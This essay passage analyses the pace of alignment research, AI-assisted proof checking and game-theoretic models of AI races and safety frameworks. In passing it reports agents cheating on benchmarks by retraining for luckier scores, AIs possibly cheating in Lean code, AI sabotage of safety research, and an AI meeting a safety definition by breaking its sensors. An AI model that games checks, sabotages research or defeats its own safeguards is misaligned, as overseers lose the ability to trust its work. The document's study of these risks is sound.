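If half of a job has to be done in sequence, 100 workers finish it only about twice as fast as one. If 5 per cent does, they finish about 17 times as fast.

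To see what this does to a race, suppose that the theory would take one person 60 years and is half serial, while a careless AGI would take one person 500 years and is 5 per cent serial. The numbers are only illustrative:

| People on each project | Years to finish the theory | Years to build a careless AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.0 | 72.5 |
| 100 | 30.3 | 29.8 |
| 1,000 | 30.0 | 25.5 |

Going from ten people to 1,000 brings the careless AGI forward by 47 years and the theory by only three.

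A reply from June 2013 pointed out that economic growth is not the same as adding people. If the population stays the same, growth means each person gets more done. A researcher whose car drives itself can think on the way to work, and will get further before retiring and leaving the problem to a newcomer who knows nothing about it. That should help serial research most. In the table, doubling everyone's speed halves every figure, so whichever project was ahead stays ahead. But growth also pays for more AI researchers and computers, and it's hard to say which effect is larger.

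The alignment researcher Paul Christiano rejected more of the argument. He thought growth speeds up most of what people are trying to do, including education and better government. It does not speed up ageing or natural disasters, and it speeds up wars and accidents less. He therefore expected growth to help on balance, provided people are mostly trying to do good things. He also saw no reason to think that adding researchers to a field worsens understanding of its subject. Nobody worries that if more engineers work on a dam, one will stumble on a makeshift way to build it before the others understand it.

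The dam comparison leaves out rivals, since engineers on a single dam can agree to wait. But Christiano was right that Yudkowsky had assumed a particular kind of problem. Yudkowsky gave odds of between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 (67 to 80 per cent) that Friendly AI contains problems that need insight and that extra people can't solve faster. He didn't recommend slowing the economy, because he thought trying to would have a tiny effect and might be risky. If he was right about the research, though, money that arrives a few years before the deadline can't get the theory finished in time. Money would have to go towards starting a few people early or delaying the deadline.

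### What MIRI's researchers produced

MIRI's own work is the obvious evidence of how fast such research goes. Some of it came out of a workshop in November 2012. Christiano then developed what Muehlhauser, in a conversation published by Open Philanthropy, called probabilistic metamathematics. A consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences, so Christiano used probabilities instead. If the system gives a sentence a probability strictly between *a* and *b*, it is also certain that the probability lies in that range. It can then know its own beliefs to within any margin of error, though never exactly. An AI would need something like this to judge successors that think as it does.

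MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) lists several later results. Logical induction is a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. Cartesian frames describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and the world. Infra-Bayesianism deals with a reasoner whose hypotheses may all be wrong, as they surely would be for an AI in a world more complicated than itself. These results make progress on questions that Muehlhauser's early list could state only loosely, but none is a design for a safe AI.

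In 2017 MIRI put its main effort into a different programme, most of which it kept secret. The researchers wanted to build AI on new foundations that would make it easier to align than networks trained in the usual way. Three years later, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. He didn't know whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. They stopped partly because Soares thought the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. He thought that in such a case it is better to give up and try something with a real chance.

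This failure is stronger evidence against the secret programme than against the older mathematics, which a few people continued. But MIRI didn't expect the mathematics to be ready in time either. In late 2023, shortly before it announced its turn to policy, MIRI asked most of its researchers how many years away AGI was, and the median answer was nine.

One reader of that announcement thought MIRI was giving up too early. The reader estimated that only 10 or 20 people had ever tried an original approach, and that many of them shared the same basic ideas. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the substance they thought light waves travelled through, until Einstein showed in 1905 that they could do without it. Even five years earlier, an observer of the field would have seen little sign that this was coming.

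The reader wanted more people to start from different assumptions, which is a good answer to Amdahl's law. Each line of research may be serial, but many people can follow different lines at once, and only one has to succeed. If each line has a 2 per cent chance of finishing in time and they are independent, 15 lines give a 26 per cent chance of at least one success, and 50 lines give 64 per cent. But the extra lines add nothing if they all rest on the same mistaken idea.

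Finding those people may be difficult. In the LessWrong discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026), a former alignment researcher doubted that anyone could direct newcomers to the parts of the problem that matter. He thought that even three times the alignment research done in the past two decades wouldn't come close to a solution.

### Can the theory do without experiments?

The pace of this research would be easier to judge if its results could fail a test, but critics complain that they can't. In *Agent foundations*, an essay about the field that grew out of MIRI's work, Altair (2025) says he finds it hard even to think of a relevant experiment. He wants to understand powerful agents, which don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to build just for study, and today's models don't show the behaviour he is interested in. He believes researchers already have the facts they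 need but haven't yet understood them. He takes Turing's 1936 work on computation as a precedent, because he doubts that Turing ever got stuck on a point that an experiment could have settled.

In reply to the essay, a commenter saw no reason to believe that a theory of agents applies to AGI if it explains nothing about humans or current AI models. Humans are intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and anyone can run cheap experiments on current models. Researchers clearly don't know how closely the systems they want to align resemble the agents in the theory. The commenter added that most elegant mathematics never finds a use, and that computation may be unusual in having such a neat definition.

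Another reader replied that scientists have often found important concepts by thinking. Einstein used thought experiments to work out his ideas about simultaneous events, and Schrödinger predicted that the hereditary material would be an irregular crystal. The reader added that most experiments also lead nowhere, so a long list of useless theories doesn't discredit theory. The commenter answered that scientists could rely on those ideas only after checking them against observations.

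I think Altair's defence works for proving theorems but not for applying them to real machines. Löb's theorem limits any AI that approves its successors by proof in the way Yudkowsky described, and no experiment could overturn it. But only observation can show whether a real AI works like that, and today's don't. Altair also cites the nuclear physicists who got their first detonations mostly right, but they had already measured how nuclei split in the laboratory. Researchers may be able to develop much of the theory without experiments, but they can't use it to justify confidence in an actual machine until someone has shown that the machine fits the theory's assumptions.

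### When proofs became cheap

Jacob Steinhardt told Yudkowsky in 2013 that he wasn't sure mathematicians had the best skills for this work. In 2026, AI made one of mathematicians' skills widely available.

Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45 per cent of them with code in Lean, a proof-checking language. OpenAI has retracted three, all without Lean code, because of a sign error. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Armstrong (2026) writes in *Autoformalization is now very easy* that translating research mathematics into Lean went from possible to easy in six months. He and his collaborators translated a 145-page paper of his in about 36 hours. According to FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026), people and AI agents took about half a month to formalize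 Perelman's proof of the conjecture, which other mathematicians had needed more than 500 pages to explain.

Yudkowsky wanted a computer-assisted proof that an AI is friendly, and Goertzel doubted that anyone could produce one. In May 2026 Yudhister Kumar argued on LessWrong that making proofs easier to produce would help safety more than capability. Developers can make AI more capable by trying many things and keeping whatever works, and theory has contributed little to this in the past 20 years. Safety methods have to work every time, so they depend more on theory.

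Kumar also expected AI to master mathematics before AI research. He predicted that by early 2027 an AI would outperform nearly every human expert at solving almost any well-specified mathematical problem. In the forecasts he cited, a superhuman AI researcher didn't arrive until December 2028. In between, he expected people's ability to verify AI systems to improve faster than the systems themselves. He thought this would matter most if alignment is hard, because people would then most need guarantees. But he knew of nobody who could usefully spend more than $100 million on computing to produce mathematics relevant to safety.

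His forecast about mathematics has held up well. The gap he hoped for is less certain, because AI is speeding up capability research too. In *Import AI 478*, Clark (2026) describes a start-up where one researcher trained a coding model from scratch in three and a half months, using less than $10 million of computing. Clark says this would have taken a team of ten or more a year earlier.

### What Resolution did with a week and $135,000

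Clark also reports the best example so far of what Kumar wanted. The safety group Resolution used AI agents to translate a famous theorem, the resolution of singularities, into Lean. A researcher first worked with agents on two plans, a short one that people could follow and a 112-page one that broke the proof into small steps and stayed close to the published literature. One agent then ran the project, assigning others to work out the mathematics, write the Lean code and check that the work was on track. The project took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean.

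The theorem, which Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, shows how to replace a shape that has crossings or sharp points with a smooth one. It matters for AI because such shapes appear when a network learns. Take a tiny model that predicts *y* = *a* × *b* × *x*, and suppose the right answer is always zero. Any setting with *a* = 0 or *b* = 0 is perfect, so the best settings form two lines that cross. In singular learning theory, which studies such cases, learning from *n* examples favours the solution with the lowest value of approximately:

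*n* × loss + *λ* × ln *n*

The number *λ* measures how complicated a solution is in practice, and mathematicians calculate it using Hironaka's theorem. An ordinary model with two adjustable numbers has a *λ* of 1. The crossing lines reduce it to ½, so during learning this model behaves like a simpler one.

Many settings of a network's parameters fit its training data about equally well. A theory of this kind might explain which one training produces, and so which goals the network ends up with. Such a theory is much closer to current AI than Löb's theorem is. Resolution has already used its Lean library to extend parts of the theory, and hopes eventually to shape how models learn.

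But Hironaka's theorem was more than 60 years old, and the agents had a detailed literature to follow. The project shows that known mathematics has become easy to check, not that agents can find a theory nobody has written. Such a theory may also help capability. One of Kumar's readers warned that a full understanding of singular learning theory might lead to better ways of training networks. If researchers can control what a model learns, some will want to use that control to make it more capable.

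### The step before the proof

Several readers thought Kumar had misidentified the bottleneck. One wrote that there are basically no well-defined mathematical problems whose solutions would help much with AGI. Turning the important questions into mathematics would be most of the work, and nobody knows a general method for doing it.

In decision theory, for example, an agent that chooses by logic may need to work out what would happen if it took an action that it can prove it won't take. That means working out what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. Ordinary logic can't help, because anything follows from a false statement. Researchers want a definition that gives sensible answers, but they can't check it against real cases, because a false mathematical statement is never true. An AI mathematician can't prove the right theorem about such cases until somebody has defined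 them.

By Amdahl's law, the time AI saves depends on how much of the work it speeds up. Suppose AI cuts the time needed for proofs to almost nothing but doesn't speed up the rest of the work. Researchers would finish the theory about ten times as fast if proofs were 90 per cent of the work, but only about 1.25 times as fast if they were 20 per cent.

Kumar replied that the two kinds of work aren't so separate. A researcher with a rough definition can ask an AI what follows from it, discover an absurd consequence the same afternoon and try another definition. He expected this to help most with questions that are already close to mathematics, such as how to break a neural network into understandable circuits. He agreed that some questions, including whether different people's values would converge, can't yet be stated precisely enough for this to help. Coherent extrapolated volition requires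 answering a question close to that one.

Even a precise statement can be the wrong one. Suppose someone defines a safe AI as one that never causes harm that its sensors record. An AI that breaks its sensors satisfies this definition, and the proof checker Lean would accept a correct proof that it does. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found a milder mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. The Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the written paper. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of written mathematics is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result doesn't rule out getting one important definition right, but ordinary words like "harm" are much vaguer than the terms in a paper on fluids.

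Xena recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it, partly because AIs may cheat. It notes that nobody has done this systematically for OpenAI's papers. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Lean experts Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's power in mathematics but fear that rushing to formalise everything would do lasting damage.

On 6 December, Bhatt and Kollár (2026), in *Resolutions*, published 4.5 million lines of Lean that an anonymous person had sent them. The code extends the resolution of singularities to number systems that Hironaka's theorem doesn't cover. Their computer took several days to check it. An AI wrote explanations of some of the results, but the two mathematicians had only glanced at these explanations and wouldn't vouch for them. Mathematicians can welcome such a proof before they understand it, because the statement of the theorem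 is short and experts can study the proof later. But before relying on a proof that an AI is friendly, people would have to understand every definition in the statement, and a statement about a whole AI and what is good for humanity could be very long.

Cryptographers solved a similar problem when they replaced the vague word "secret" with a precise definition. They call a cipher secure if an attacker who picks two messages, and then sees one of them encrypted, has no noticeably better than even chance of guessing which it was. This definition let them prove theorems about ciphers, given assumptions about which calculations are hard. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a new non-profit whose founders include cryptographers, and it hopes to do the same for AI safety. It also plans to find out which kinds of safety are impossible to guarantee, so that people don't wait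 for them. But a definition of friendliness can't ignore meaning as easily as the definition of secrecy, which doesn't depend on what the messages say.

### Can AI do the rest of the research?

An AI that could find the right definitions would change Yudkowsky's argument more than one that finds proofs. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith proposes that people first aim for an AI that safely does this research as well as the best human experts. Building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and may be much easier. People could then use it to help with the rest of the work.

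Apart from deliberate sabotage by an AI, the main difficulty is telling whether its work is good. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. He is more worried about conceptual research, which people check mainly by thinking about it. Human experts already disagree about which alignment research is good. He hopes that AIs can first do a huge amount of experimental work, including on how to detect sabotage, and that this will make it safer to trust them with conceptual research.

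So far the evidence supports his optimism about research that people can check by experiment. Chen and colleagues set AI agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour and compared them with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On all seven problems that the researchers tried, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results.

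The comparison favours the agents because they could try a method, see its score and try again, while the human researchers had no chance to revise their ideas. The agents' winning result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4 per cent of the attempts, mostly by agents that retrained the same model hoping for a luckier score.

More importantly, every problem had a benchmark, so the agents could always check whether they were improving. Five agents worked on each problem at the same time and shared what they found. Research like this can go faster with more workers. Even then, Chen and colleagues fear that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because some failures appear only when an agent has worked for days, and each test of a fix would then take days too.

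Friendly AI theory has no benchmark, so researchers have to judge for themselves which ideas are promising. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Even some ordinary kinds of misbehaviour are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, so the agents would have nothing to measure their progress against.

Poor judgement is especially harmful in serial research. Suppose a theory depends on ten choices between two directions, and nobody can tell that a choice was wrong until the end. A researcher who chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time has about an 11 per cent chance of getting all ten right. At 60 per cent, the chance is 0.6 per cent. If a proof checker or an experiment exposed each mistake at once, either success rate would be good enough, because the researcher could go back and take the other direction.

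AIs may eventually have the judgement this takes. Carlsmith expects that an AI able to take control from people could also do alignment research at the level of top experts. If so, somebody will probably have such an AI for at least a while before it is too late. By thinking faster, it could shorten serial research, which adding more people can't do. If the theory needs 30 more insights, and people would take a year to reach each one, an AI that takes a week for each would finish in about seven months. But if people then spend a month checking each insight before the AI builds on it, the work takes about three years. A company only a few months ahead of its rivals would have to skip most of the checks or persuade them to wait.

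## What models of an AI race predict about safety

A company a few months ahead of its rivals has to decide how many safety checks it has time to run, and its rivals face the same decision. The launch rule left out the rivals' decisions because it treated their speed as fixed. Game theory is the mathematics of choices that depend on one another. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own.

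*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), also published in *AI & Society*, introduced the model that much of the later mathematical work builds on.

### Two teams cutting corners

Each team has a capability *c*, which stands for its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

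A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the team's enmity, or how much it minds losing. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9 and the laggard 0.5, both teams know this, and *e* is 0.8. If both took full precautions, the leader would win safely and the laggard would get a payoff of only 0.2. The laggard could instead win by lowering its safety to just below 0.6, which would raise its payoff to almost 0.6. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its own precautions, which gives the laggard a reason to cut further.

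The teams stop cutting safety when the leader's is at 0.5 and the laggard's is at 0.1. Both then score 0.4, and the model gives the tie to the leader. The laggard could overtake with one more small cut, but it would then have at most a 10 per cent chance of a success worth 1. If it loses, there is a 50 per cent chance that the leader succeeds, which is worth 0.2 to the laggard, so overtaking gains it nothing. The leader therefore wins, as it would have if neither team had cut corners, but with a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

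If Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, the general result is:

leader's safety = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

If the advantage shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 87.5 per cent. If the advantage stays at 0.4 and *e* falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the leader can take full precautions.

### More teams, more hostility and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues then calculated the average risk when each team's capability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to *µ*. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so when *µ* is high, skill matters more than risk-taking.

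The simplest case is the one in which teams don't know even their own capabilities. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds risk. The gain and the loss balance when:

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

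| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*µ*) | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Greater enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous or leaves the danger unchanged, and the danger falls or stays the same as skill matters more to winning. Adding teams nearly always increases the danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

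Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can increase the danger. A team that knows nothing about capabilities can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, so it has less reason to try. When each team knows only its own strength, weak teams cut corners, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When everyone's strength is public, even a very strong leader will cut corners if the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often than all the teams being weak. But in the last row, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge because enmity and the importance of skill are both low.

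The model also assumes that each point of safety reduces a team's speed by a full point. If it reduced speed by a quarter of a point, teams would gain a quarter as much from skipping safety work, which is equivalent to multiplying *µ* by four. The risks in the fourth row would then fall to those in the first. Teams have no competitive reason to skip safety work that also makes their AI more useful.

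### When luck decides the winner

Two nearly equal teams give up almost all their safety in this model because the tiniest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead in score))

The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives 95 per cent. In the main example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. At lower values, luck matters more, so close rivals gain little by cutting corners, and public knowledge helps by showing weak teams that they are too far behind for racing to be worthwhile.

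They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's arsenal, and the United States, believing itself far behind, built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented some of that race. But Sputnik's launch, which publicly proved that the Soviet Union was a close rival, made the United States hurry its own satellite.

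Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each side benefits less from its own care and takes fewer precautions. This case seems closer to the situation of today's AI companies, several of which are running powerful systems at the same time.

### Rivals who can wait

In these models, each team chooses its safety level once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states instead decide repeatedly whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. A state that deploys can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better.

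They found that a close race can be safer than an unequal one. A hostile laggard that is capable enough to have a real chance will gamble on the most powerful version of its technology at once. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a technology it understood better, so it would take less risk. A laggard that is hopelessly behind, or only moderately hostile, prefers to wait. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment with human players that supports the concern about laggards.

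Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can make a disaster more likely. In one example with fairly low enmity, neither state uses its most powerful version if each attempt has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Below about 17 per cent, both always use it. Research that cut the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore raise the total risk. Larger improvements reduce the danger, and so do small ones if the rivals are hostile enough to be using the most powerful version already.

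Competition can also slow deployment. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found that companies may rush to be first, or may hold back to learn from a rival's experience. Choi et al. expect a rush to be more likely when the companies' systems are similar.

### Could selfish rivals hold back?

In the 2013 model, *e* reflects fear of disaster as well as dislike of the rival. Suppose that a safe win is worth 1, losing to a safe rival costs *W* compared with winning, and a disaster is worth −*C*. Converting these values to the scale that Armstrong and colleagues used gives:

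*e* = *W* / (1 + *C*)

If *W* is 1 and *C* is 9, *e* is only 0.1, and the leader takes full precautions whenever its advantage is at least 0.1. So bitter enemies can behave quite safely if they fear a disaster enough.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, used values like these to ask whether a pause on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. A state in their model either pauses, with full safety, or races, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. To simplify their model, take two equal states, set *W* to 1, and assume that a state that races always beats one that pauses. One state's expected payoffs are then:

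| Its choice | *C* = 1, rival pauses | *C* = 1, rival races | *C* = 3, rival pauses | *C* = 3, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.15 | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| Race | 0.70 | 0.275 | 0.40 | −0.025 |

When *C* is 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to pause can't be relied on without enforcement. When *C* is 3, a state still does better by racing if its rival races, but it now does better by pausing if its rival pauses. The states then only need to trust each other to pause. In this simplified version, pausing becomes the better response to a rival that pauses once *C* passes about 2.3.

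Roussel and colleagues found two other possibilities. Both states may prefer to pause whatever the other does, or the leading state may pause out of fear while the laggard races to overtake it. Citing surveys and public statements, they argue that fear of losing control of AI is growing, which would make a pause more stable. But governments' choices will depend on their own estimates of *C*, which public surveys may not reveal.

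If the rival is certain to race, fear of catastrophe does not affect a state's decision, because in this simplified game the risk is 15 per cent whoever wins. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the cancellation effect. It no longer holds when the two sides disagree about the danger, which can lead to what the paper calls the Saviour's Trap. Suppose each state thinks its own AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 30 per cent chance. Each then believes that it makes the world safer by winning, so the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the more reason it has to race.

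Trust also depends on what rivals can see. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that must each decide when to stop for good. When the risk is high, each wants to stop if the other does. But if each thinks the other is probably a fanatic who will never stop, both keep going until disaster strikes. The same may happen if news of a stop travels too slowly. Faster news usually helps, but when trust is moderate it can at first make things worse, because each company prefers to wait for the other to stop.

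Their second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets companies pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. The companies race if the danger of getting ahead of the safety research is low, and keep pace with the research out of self-interest if the danger is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible. A company that can hide its best AI models can more easily build a lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

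This result is the opposite of the 2013 warning about knowledge, but the two are compatible. A team that chooses its precautions once may use knowledge of its rival only to work out whether cutting corners is worthwhile. Companies that choose repeatedly need to know what their rivals are doing so that they can reward restraint and punish cheating.

### How much one company's restraint achieves

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies as they move from an AI that automates the engineering of machine learning to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, if the companies race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. If one rule held them all to the same pace, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, it would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1 per cent.

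The companies race partly because each wants the commercial prize and partly because each counts only the third of the harm that would fall on itself, not the full harm it may cause to all three. Gan attributes about 65 per cent of the difference in risk to the contest for the prize. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, that share falls to 44 per cent.

These figures are weaker evidence than their precision suggests. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the strength of the rivalry so that the companies would race as fast as he had assumed. The model therefore shows how strong the rivalry would have to be to produce such a race, but not that it is that strong.

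The comparison between policies is more useful. Requiring every company to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety, instead of 5 per cent, reduces the risk only from 75 to 54 per cent, because the companies still race. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, to do little to slow the race. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

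If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way, so the risk falls much less than under a common rule. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is more hopeful about what one company can achieve. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the paper found that rivals should slow down if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously. The commitment has to be convincing because rivals have little reason to slow down if the company can quietly speed up again.

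Their model also explains why a company might race to build an AGI that it expects to do more harm than good. If others will build it anyway, the company will suffer any disaster whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. This happens only when there are enough competitors. With fewer competitors, giving each company more resources can reduce the risk, because it can then put more into both safety and speed. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only a few companies.

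The models disagree most sharply about openness. Gan calculates that if every company published its discoveries about AI capabilities immediately, all of them would slow to the common pace, because nobody could get ahead. In the 2013 model, making teams equal is the worst possible change for safety, because how carefully the leader works depends on its lead. The results differ because Gan's companies compete only on speed and spend a fixed amount on safety, whereas teams in the 2013 model can also win by dropping precautions. Publishing discoveries would therefore help only if something else prevented companies from dropping precautions.

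### What a careful project should do

Under the formula Δ/*e*, the laggard's enmity limits how safe even a careful leader can be, because it determines when the laggard stops cutting corners. In the worked case, a leader that didn't mind losing would still have to launch with a 50 per cent risk, because letting the laggard win would be worse. The leader can reduce that risk only by getting further ahead or by lowering the laggard's enmity.

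A careful project that is behind has more influence. If it wouldn't mind the leader winning safely, and the leader knows this, the leader can take full precautions without fear of losing to a last-minute gamble on safety. The project helps most by convincing the leader that it won't gamble, provided that no reckless team is close behind.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds prize-sharing to the 2013 model as one way to make a rival less desperate. Suppose that *e* is 1 and both teams promise to give the loser a quarter of the winnings. A win is then worth 0.75 and a loss to a safe rival 0.25, which reduces *e* to two thirds. If the leader has an advantage of 0.4, its safety rises from 40 to 60 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest merging teams, building trust and choosing research directions where taking risks gains little.

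A careful project should usually share methods that make safety easier to achieve, since these reduce what a rival gains by neglecting it. It should be more cautious about sharing a method that makes a very dangerous system only slightly safer. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share such work until it reduces the risk substantially.

Neither the models nor Shulman's comment on Yudkowsky's essay rules out cutting a precaution to beat a more reckless rival. But the cut is worthwhile only if the better chance of winning outweighs the worse expected outcome if the project wins. Suppose that a project's AI has a 70 per cent chance of turning out well, its rival's has a 20 per cent chance, and each is equally likely to win. The overall chance of a good outcome is 45 per cent. If cutting a precaution lowers the project's 70 per cent to 60 per cent but raises its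 chance of winning to 65 per cent, the overall chance becomes 46 per cent, so the cut is barely worthwhile.

Shulman's warning about bias matters because small errors can reverse this result. If the rival's AI actually has a 40 per cent chance of a good outcome, the same cut lowers the overall chance from 55 to 53 per cent. The project may also overlook the rival's response. If the rival cuts its own safety from 20 to 10 per cent and the race becomes even again, the overall chance falls to 35 per cent, ten points lower than if the project had kept its precautions.

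## What competition has done to safety work at AI companies

The leading AI companies have published safety frameworks that include rules on whether they will relax a precaution because a rival has done so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all written that their safeguards may depend on what other developers do, though under different conditions.

### What a company may do if a rival is careless

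OpenAI added its clause on rivals in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

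Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and said that OpenAI had made its previously required tests for disinformation voluntary. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the new text, makes the more basic complaint that the framework isn't much of a commitment. For example, OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond if a model reached the most dangerous capability level on its scale. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

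Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that some precautions do little for society unless every relevant developer takes them. Whether it adopted them might therefore depend on whether others did. Version 3.1 (2026) tightened other parts of the framework, adding a new kind of capability level to track and a stronger security standard. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes both changes but finds the new section on governance thin. It says the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

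Anthropic's position on rivals has changed the most. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic would have consulted governments first. By May 2025 the exception was in a footnote and its conditions were much easier to meet. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that doing so would then add only a little to the total risk. In 2026 it rewrote the whole policy around the problem of rivals.

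### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Under Anthropic's 2025 rules, a model that passed certain thresholds needed stricter safeguards. If the company couldn't apply them or find an equally good stopgap, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete the model's weights if it couldn't protect them from theft. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

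The company's change log shows what it loosened and tightened in each main revision:

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Up to six months of improvements between full tests, instead of three; fewer fixed rules on how to test | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; company must argue that a model is well below each threshold |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
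| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No unconditional promise to pause | Public safety goals; risk reports every three to six months; outside review in some cases |
| 3.2, April 2026 | None | An outside trust can request external reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees, instead of to all staff with regular clearance | Company must disclose every redaction |

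Versions 3.1 and 3.3 mostly clarified definitions. In December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the newest.

Anthropic's stated reasons for most of these changes had nothing to do with rivals. For example, it dropped sophisticated insiders from the security standard because it thought the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk. It cited competition only for version 3.0. In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely, so it gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to choose.

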